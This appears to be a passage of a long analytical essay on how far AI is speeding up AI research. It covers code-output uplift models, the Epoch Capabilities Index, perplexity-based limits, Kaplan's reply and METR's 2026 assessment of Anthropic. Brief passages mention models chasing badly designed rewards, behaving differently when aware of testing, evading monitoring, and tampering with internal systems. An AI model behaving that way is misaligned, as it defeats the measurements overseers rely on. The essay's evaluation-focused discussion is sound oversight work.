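- total working time is fixed, and people divide it between coding and other work in the way that produces the most research value
- the contributors in the average are comparable over time, and the extra code comes mainly from research rather than other jobs
- a standard economic formula describes how coding and other work combine to produce research

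The simplest such formula is the Cobb–Douglas function. If $c$ is the amount of code, $o$ is the amount of other work and $\beta$ is the original share of time spent coding, research output is

$$Y=c^{\beta}o^{1-\beta}$$

With this formula, the best division of time doesn't change when coding gets faster. Researchers still spend half their time on other work and produce the same amount of it, while code rises by a factor $M=8$. The uplift is therefore

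$$U=M^{\beta}=8^{0.5}\approx2.83$$

Kwa then varies the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which describes how easily code can replace other work. It is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case and lower if the two are more useful together, like left and right shoes. If AI makes coding $g$ times faster, then

$$U=\left[\beta g^{\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)},\qquad M=\frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

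Setting $M=8$ gives these results:

| $\sigma$ | Coding speedup $g$ | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of little use without other work, people would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also leave them much more time for everything else. This is partly a coincidence, because the two effects nearly cancel when $M$ is close to 7.4. If code had risen 20-fold, lowering $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the uplift from 4.5 to 3.4.

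Kwa argues that code must be able to replace some of the other half of the job, because the amount of code at Anthropic rose eightfold. If it couldn't, each research result would need code and other work in fixed proportion ($\sigma=0$). Then, even if writing code took no time, researchers could only move all their time to the other work. They would do twice as much of it, so research output could at most double. The amount of code would also at most double, because nobody would have a use for more.

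This reply assumes that people write only code worth the time it takes. But useful code might have doubled while the rest of the increase was padding or tools nobody needed. The eightfold rise could therefore mean that code substitutes well for other work, or that much of the new code is worth little. Records of researchers' time would help narrow down $\sigma$, but they wouldn't measure the code's value.

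Redwood Research took the second view in October 2025, guessing that the uplift would be below 2 even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes very low-value code easy to produce. A reader objected that good companies control the quality of the code they merge, but a reviewer can confirm that a tool is well written without checking whether anyone needed it.

Kwa tries to estimate how much wordier AI code is. In METR's first productivity trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (a 95% interval). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. In a version of his model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, this correction lowers the uplift from between 2.33 and 2.66 to between 1.84 and 2.08.

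Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the recent increase. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, yet code per person rose to 5.8 times that level in the next quarter and then to 8 times. His central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. The uplift could be higher if AI also speeds up other work. A 1.3-fold speedup there would raise the Cobb–Douglas estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

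Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, gives more weight to the weaknesses of the data. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and half of it has very little value, the amount of useful code has risen only about 2.7-fold, and the Cobb–Douglas uplift is about 1.6. Since modest changes to these assumptions move the estimate above or below 2, the code count is good evidence of some uplift but can't establish that it exceeds 2.

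### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues identify three especially important unknowns. One is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside AI companies, meaning how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability is falling. Another is how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and AI inference. The third is how much models contribute directly to research, for example the share of technical advances that AI produces. The main items on their wish list are:

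| Data companies could publish | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Uncertain estimates |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Estimates of total staff |
| Compute spending on experiments, by area and over time | Rough estimates, such as 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 |
| Spending on inference for research | Almost nothing |
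| Total research spending, with a matching price index | Estimates of compute spending at several companies |
| Spending on training data | Very few estimates |
| Agents' results on real model-training problems | Benchmark scores |
| Trials of how much a more capable model raises productivity | Mostly staff surveys |

How a company divides its research spending can show how much each input contributes. A company that wants the most research for its money should shift spending until an extra dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys. Under standard assumptions, an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. For example, if inference makes up 10% of research spending, 1% more inference raises research effort by about 0.1%. If the company has misjudged how much each input helps, the shares still show how much it believes each one contributes.

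Total spending needs its own price index because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. A company with a flat budget could be buying much more computing power each year.

Spending records can't show how far extra staff could make up for a shortage of compute. A company could test this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of both, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

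### Who can check the records

Companies would collect most of this information themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources, and develop surveys and time-tracking software. Companies could also hire outsiders to collect data by a standard method, which would make the results easier to trust and compare. The researchers want governments to set up confidential reporting for sensitive records, such as how companies divide their compute and what role AI plays in major decisions. Governments might then publish only totals for the whole industry.

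Companies keep some of the most useful data secret for commercial reasons. Disclosing how a company divides its compute would show competitors how many resources it has and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives investors detailed spending figures, but according to Tom's Hardware, the filing doesn't explain how the company divides compute between training, research and customers.

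Evaluators embedded in a company could compare its published figures with the underlying records. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic accepts such evaluators. But evaluators with access may not be able to publish all the evidence they see. Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from METR's October assessment.

A company might distort a published metric, either understating automation to avoid government intervention or exaggerating it to impress investors. It can do either without publishing a false number. For example, counting scripts and experimental code raises the share of code that AI wrote. A rule that people must approve every agent's action makes a permission list look strict, even if those people approve everything without reading it. And a company that searches less thoroughly for sabotage will report fewer incidents.

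Staff can also distort a metric if their pay or status depends on it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. If it did, they could have agents write more code with almost no effort. Publishing related records together would make this easier to spot, because a sudden rise in code without a matching rise in experiments or completed projects would need an explanation.

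## Putting overall capability on a single scale

Company records show how much a company uses AI, but not how much better its models are getting. No single benchmark can show this for long either. Within a few years, models score near the maximum on a test, and older models all score near zero on the harder test that replaces it. To compare models several generations apart, evaluators need a measure that doesn't depend on any one test. Two candidates are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

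### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses item response theory, a statistical method that also underlies modern IQ tests. Each model $m$ gets an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score, as a fraction of full marks, is

$$s_{m,b}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a steeper slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrower range of ability. METR fits the same kind of curve for time horizons, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it, whereas Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' scores.

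Epoch looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model doesn't have to take every benchmark, because its results on any subset are enough to estimate its ability.

Suppose an older benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, and a newer one has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2. The formula gives these scores for two models:

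| | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 150 | $\sigma(0.5)=62\%$ | $\sigma(-2)=12\%$ |
| Model with ability 160 | $\sigma(1.5)=82\%$ | $\sigma(0)=50\%$ |

The same ten-point difference in ability is worth 20 percentage points on one test and 38 on the other. Now suppose a third model has taken only the newer test and scored 73%. Solving the formula for ability gives

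$$C=D+\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=160+\frac{\ln(0.73/0.27)}{0.2}\approx165$$

so the model should score about 88% on the older test, which it never took.

Benchmark scores can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying them all by ten and dividing every slope by ten. Epoch therefore has to choose. In its original units, the best models improved by only about 0.6 a year, according to Epoch AI. On the current scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These are the only two models without a margin of error, so they are probably the fixed points. If so, any raw ability $C$ converts to

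$$\text{ECI}=130+20\times\frac{C-C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}$$

Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a model that scores 150 isn't 50% more capable than one that scores 100.

### Scores and the yearly trend

Epoch AI published a set of scores based on data from 1 September 2026. Some of the models that held the record when they came out are:

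| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

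The data stop in mid-August, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5 had the highest score, but GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points, so the order at the top was uncertain.

Epoch fitted one straight line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to ten record-setting models of the older kind. Scores rose by 14 points a year for the reasoning models and by 6 for the others. At the faster rate, the 6.4-point width of Fable 5's interval equals more than five months of progress. Extended to 12 November 2026, the line for reasoning models reaches 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model.

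Older models' scores also shift, because each new benchmark result changes the whole fit. In an earlier Epoch AI dataset, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1.

Anthropic has adapted Epoch's code for its own index, AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models have results on both the internal and the public tests, so the two sets of data are only loosely connected and AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. The internal tests let Anthropic score models it hasn't released, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Anthropic uses the growth of AECI as one sign of whether its progress is speeding up.

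### Whether every point is the same size

A claim that progress is steady or accelerating requires an interval scale. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued that no such scale exists for AI.

If the best model scores 100, 110 and 120 at equally spaced dates, progress looks steady. The squares of those scores rank the models identically but rise by 2,100 and then 2,300, so progress seems to accelerate. It is tempting to reply that the ECI isn't arbitrary, because Epoch fitted it to thousands of real test results. But the squared scale can fit those results exactly as well. If $\tilde C=C^2$, then

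$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(\sqrt{\tilde C}-D_b)\big)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C-D_b)\big)$$

and every predicted score stays the same. Only the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve in ability itself, rather than in its square root, favours the original scale. Epoch makes this assumption for every benchmark, and Lewis notes that real benchmarks follow the curve only roughly.

Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve matters much for the broad picture, since other common curves would mainly change the gaps between neighbouring models. He is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the models, because designers write tests that separate current models from one another. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, just as companies released models that were unusually good at those tasks. The formula gives each model a single ability score, so a strength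 in reasoning counts as higher ability overall. This could make steady progress look like an acceleration.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, though Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, which is what he would expect if the index had shifted towards reasoning. Epoch had found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and considered this consistent with a 40% speedup in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Lewis replies that both measures could share the same distortion, because METR's suite also switches from simple tasks to multi-step ones at about the level models had reached at the time.

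The changing mix of benchmarks is a more serious objection to the 2024 acceleration than relabelling is. If $h$ is any smooth relabelling of the scale, the new rate of progress is

$$\frac{d}{dt}h(C)=h'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

When the rate of progress changes suddenly, $C$ is the same just before and just after the change, so $h'(C)$ multiplies both rates equally. If the rate doubles on one scale, it doubles on all of them. Relabelling can therefore create or remove a gradual acceleration but not an abrupt one. But Epoch's two lines are based on only 23 models, too few to distinguish an abrupt break from a change spread over a year. An abrupt change in the tests could also produce an abrupt break in the scores by itself.

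Evaluators could avoid part of the problem by choosing benchmarks that all have the same slope $\alpha$. A gain of $\Delta$ points would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{\alpha\Delta}$ on every test. Lewis accepts that this would be a true interval scale, but of success at answering benchmark questions rather than of capability. He gives the example of two people who get 6/10 and 4/10 on a maths test, where nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

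### Anchoring the scale to compute, time or money

According to Lewis, Epoch answers that the ECI is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, and that a change in its trend therefore indicates a real change in the pace of progress. This restates the disputed assumption, and a better reply is to convert scores into a quantity that already has a natural unit.

Suppose that with the methods of some past year, a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations scores 140 and one trained with $10^{26}$ scores 146. A new model scores 146 after training with only $10^{25}$. Its better methods are worth a tenfold increase in compute. If someone squares all the scores, the new model still matches the old one that used ten times the compute, so the answer is still ten. In general, let $g(K)$ be the score that the old methods reach with compute $K$. The compute they would need to reach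 a new score $S$ is then $g^{-1}(S)$, and for any relabelling $h$

$$(h\circ g)^{-1}\big(h(S)\big)=g^{-1}(S)$$

Human-equivalent expenditure, which converts an agent's score into the amount a person would need to spend to match it, has the same advantage. Epoch already combines its capability trend with data on training compute to estimate how quickly software becomes more efficient. But nobody has trained a model with 2023 methods on a 2026 budget, so $g$ is an extrapolation for the newest models. The conversion also doesn't establish that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability.

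Human time is easier to interpret, but Lewis doubts it is proportional to ability. The time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a slightly less able person can take several times as long. METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined.

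Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because what a buyer will pay for a better model shows what it is worth to that buyer. But prices and revenue also depend on competition, subsidies and how quickly customers adopt a product, so they can lag far behind what models can do. Each of these anchors gives a definite measure of something narrower, such as how much compute a new method saves, but none shows how fast capability in general is growing.

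### Anthropic's Model 2

A general index can also miss the specific ability that evaluators care about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered Model 2, an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5 that its staff were using heavily. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

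The Chinese news report *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (凤凰网, 2026) gives AECI scores, which it credits to an online commenter, and CoBench scores. CoBench tests models on real research and development tasks from inside Anthropic, so it bears more directly than AECI does on whether the models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

| | AECI | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | about 55% |
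| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | not given |
| Model 2 | 162.8 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's human researchers | not applicable | 85% |

Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, or about six weeks of progress on Epoch's trend. On CoBench, it closed about a quarter of the gap between Mythos Preview and the human researchers. Judged by AECI alone, Model 2 looked like a routine update, but CoBench showed a substantial gain in the ability most relevant to self-improvement.

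The contrast is weaker when we compare the same two models on both tests. Model 2 was 3.9 AECI points ahead of Mythos Preview. Under the logistic formula, that lead would produce the 8-point gain on CoBench if the benchmark's slope were about 0.085. That slope is fairly gentle, so the two results don't contradict each other. Without a CoBench score for Mythos 5, we can't tell how much of the gain came with the last 1.5 AECI points.

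AECI would probably understate a specialised improvement even if every score in it were accurate. If an index averages 300 benchmarks with equal weight and 20 of them test research skills, a model that improves by 15 points on those 20 and not at all on the rest gains only one point overall. According to 凤凰网, Model 2 was stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas and weaker in others. A company that wants early warning of automated research should therefore track research tests separately, however good its general index is.

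### Perplexity

Perplexity doesn't depend on benchmarks. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then test it on text they kept out of the training data. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

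$L$ is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss, and lower values are better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, $L$ is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a measure for the whole industry. Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own codebase fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then below 0.8. Pachocki reports that models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

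Pachocki mainly argues that perplexity has stayed informative while benchmarks have become outdated. GPT-2 would score nothing on most modern tests, and GPT-4 nearly saturated the tests of GPT-2's time. Perplexity also measures the result of pretraining research in the same way whether people or AI systems did it. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

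Perplexity is precisely defined, but equal reductions in it don't necessarily represent equal gains in capability. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.5, cutting loss from 0.9 to 0.8 removes 25% of the avoidable loss, and cutting it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 33% of the remainder. If the floor is 0.65, the figures are 40% and 67%. Pachocki himself expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

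Comparisons between models can also fail because $L$ is an average per token, and each developer divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose a model's total loss on a document is 900. If the document has 1,000 tokens, $L$ is 0.9. If longer tokens reduce the count to 900, $L$ is 1.0, even though the prediction is equally good. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Developers also test on different text. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of documents would remove both problems, provided no developer had trained on the documents.

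### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

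| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on AECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch's public scores for all seven models are within about two points of their AECI scores, so these comparisons don't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks.

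GPT-4.5 is the case that most weakens the proposal. A limit doesn't need an interval scale, since a company only has to know whether a model has crossed it, but the scale must rank models in the right order. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was far more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and he suggested combining it with other measurements. Kaplan's figures are therefore evidence against using perplexity alone, not against the full proposal.

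The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could manipulate the number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that choices about how to set up training and format the test text can change the loss. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan supports this with automated misalignment scores, which were lower for larger models, at 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He adds that larger models are more aware of being tested, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

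Kaplan would instead combine a benchmark index such as the ECI, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants companies to host outside auditors and to wait before using a new model to develop the next one. An index like the ECI would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but a company can calculate it only after a model has been trained and tested. Loss can be measured during pretraining, when the company can still stop the run.

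## Measuring whether progress has sped up and how much AI caused it

A capability index can show how good each model is. To find out whether AI is speeding up AI research, evaluators must also estimate how much the rate of progress has changed and how much of that change AI caused. An evaluator can measure an acceleration correctly but misidentify its cause, for example by crediting AI with a speedup that came from extra computing power.

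METR made both estimates for Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that progress had become roughly twice as fast, and that AI had probably caused most of the speedup. The evidence for the speedup is fairly good, at least on benchmarks. The conclusion that AI caused most of it depends much more on judgment and on evidence that the public can't see.

### How evaluators fit a change in slope

The simplest method fits two straight lines that meet at a break date $\tau$. If $y$ is the best score at time $t$, then

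$$y(t)=a+bt+d\cdot\max(0,\;t-\tau)$$

Scores rise by $b$ points a year before the break and by $b+d$ after it, so progress has sped up by a factor of $(b+d)/b$. For example, an index that rose 15 points a year before the break and 28.5 after it has sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the break is abrupt, relabelling the scale doesn't change this factor.

The choice of baseline still matters, because the speed-up is the later rate divided by the earlier rate. Public scores from Epoch AI show how much Anthropic's earlier rate varies with the period chosen. The last column of the table assumes a later rate of 25 points a year.

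| Baseline | Points per year | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 to September 2025) | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 to February 2025) | 17.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February to September 2025) | 8.1 | 3.1 |

Each of these rates is based on only two models, and most of the scores have margins of error of several points. Rates from a line fitted to all the models would vary less, but they would still depend on where the baseline starts.

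A single jump can also look like a steeper slope. Suppose progress runs at 15 points a year, except that one unusually large model adds 6 extra points at once. Over the six months that include the jump, scores rise by $7.5+6=13.5$ points, or 27 points a year, which looks like a 1.8-fold acceleration. Over two years that include it, they rise by 36 points, or 18 a year, and the apparent acceleration falls to 1.2-fold. An evaluator who has only a few months of data after a break in the trend can't easily tell a one-time jump from a steeper slope.

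The choice of models also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* repeats its analysis with four ways of choosing the data. One keeps only models that beat all earlier ones, and another keeps only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turn the record into a daily series, either by carrying the best score forward or by drawing a line from each record to the next. Drawing lines keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch fitted eight curves to each version of the data, including one with a constant rate of progress, and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four capability metrics had accelerated, and the broad conclusions held for all four versions.

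An industry's growth can accelerate when no single company's does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of it. A trend in the best score can steepen for the same reason, when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead. METR avoided this problem by studying a single company.

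### What METR found at Anthropic

METR carried out its assessment between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. The passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes describe unusually broad access to Anthropic's data and staff. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and historical data on training compute and the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also saw staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents about research that agents had done on their own. It interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with the two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

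The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. From October 2025 on, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR described this as one year of benchmark progress equaling the progress made in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

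METR's overall judgment was slightly different. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a result that can be graded automatically) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. This range is wider than the confidence interval because a good fit to AECI doesn't show that AECI measures the right thing. METR's staff also disagreed, and the estimate is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

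METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Growing compute raises scores both before and after the trend steepens, so it can explain the steeper slope only if compute growth also sped up. Ruling this out removes the most obvious alternative to AI as the cause but leaves others, such as more staff, more compute for experiments, better data and better training methods.

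### The effect of unreleased models

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already reported an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because METR added models that Anthropic hadn't released. Three were recent models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022.

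Including such models is useful because a company's researchers use its newest model before the public does, so public scores lag behind progress inside the company. But evaluators have to date every model the same way. Suppose a company always releases models three months after training ends, and its models' scores rise steadily by 15 points a year. If an evaluator dates the older models by release and the newest one by the end of training, the newest model appears three months earlier than it would by release date. Scores then seem to rise 18.75 points in the year up to the newest model instead of 15, so progress looks 25% faster even though its pace hasn't changed.

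The case for a lasting change is weaker without the internal models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate, but thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos alone doesn't fit the data, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. That is still an acceleration, though smaller than a factor of 1.9.

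The redrawn graphs also suggest that the internal models aren't all independent evidence. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. dprkay infers that each is another version of the same pretrained model. If so, these two extra data points add little evidence about the slope, and the estimate depends heavily on Model 4.

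### Where the estimate could be wrong

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, includes METR's reasons for thinking that it might have erred in either direction. The acceleration could be smaller than estimated if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. It could also be smaller on work that is harder to check, because AECI concentrates on tasks with verifiable answers. Or it could be larger, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

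The concern about verifiable tasks has some support from outside Anthropic. Naam reports that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This evidence comes from a different company and covers only four months. Still, progress could double on AECI and rise much less on actual research work.

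### Turning 80% of the acceleration into a speedup

METR's published conclusion was that AI had probably caused a majority of the current acceleration. Infobae gives METR's more specific estimate of about 80%, which METR called very uncertain. One way to use this figure is to take 80% of the added rate. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate adds 0.9, and AI's part of that is 0.72. The other way treats AI and the remaining causes as factors that multiply to 1.9, and gives AI 80% of the logarithm. The results are nearly equal:

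$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)=1.72,\qquad 1.9^{0.8}\approx1.67$$

So AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast on either reading. (The 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card is a different quantity, the whole acceleration before METR added the newest models.) The choice of method matters less than the uncertainty in the two inputs:

| Total acceleration | If AI caused 50% | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
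| 1.3 | 1.15 or 1.14 | 1.24 or 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 or 1.38 | 1.72 or 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.00 or 1.73 | 2.60 or 2.41 |

Each cell gives the result for the added rate first, then for the logarithm. Within METR's range, AI's contribution could be anything from a modest gain to more than a doubling.

Both calculations also assume that progress would have continued at its old rate if nothing had changed. METR, however, had expected diminishing returns, so it thought a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some input other than training compute. If growing difficulty would have cut the rate to 0.9 of its old level, then AI and the other causes together made progress $1.9/0.9\approx2.1$ times as fast as it would otherwise have been, and 1.7 is too low.

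A 1.7-fold speedup is plausible given the estimates for individual researchers. If people's work takes up 57% of the time needed for progress, as Redwood Research's figures imply, people would have to work about 3.6 times as fast to produce that speedup. That is more than the 2.5 times that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code in July, and far less than the 12 times that staff reported in October.

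### Whether AI came too late to be the cause

The timing fits AI less well as the cause. Anthropic rates AI's role in its research on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that under 1% of the work had reached that level in February 2026, compared with 26% in August. AECI scores began to rise faster in October 2025, so research led by AI can't have started the acceleration. AI assistance to researchers might have, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

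Suppose that in late 2025 AI added 0.2 to the rate and other causes added 0.7. METR estimates that by October 2026 AI added 0.72 and other causes 0.18. If the total stayed at 1.9, the other causes lost about three quarters of their effect just as AI's effect grew. Alternatively, the rate rose during the year and a single straight line hides the rise. There are too few models to tell which happened.

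nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch's index for the whole industry sped up in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models and began to put more effort into reinforcement learning. According to nostalgebraist, this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which then dominated the top of the index, and Anthropic's models show no such change that year. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025, is visible in the public scores and was about the same size. The two companies each sped up about twofold, once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents weren't good enough at the time, so a similar speedup at Anthropic doesn't need AI as its cause either.

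This objection is serious, and a second-hand source gives it some support. A Hacker News thread started by andsoitis quotes an earlier assessment, apparently Anthropic's, that traced a previous speedup to particular advances by human researchers who had little help from the models available then. Steady growth in total training compute doesn't rule the objection out either, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But METR saw data on both kinds of training that nostalgebraist didn't, and its estimate is about AI's share in October 2026, not at the start of the break. Both could be right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI drove much of it later.

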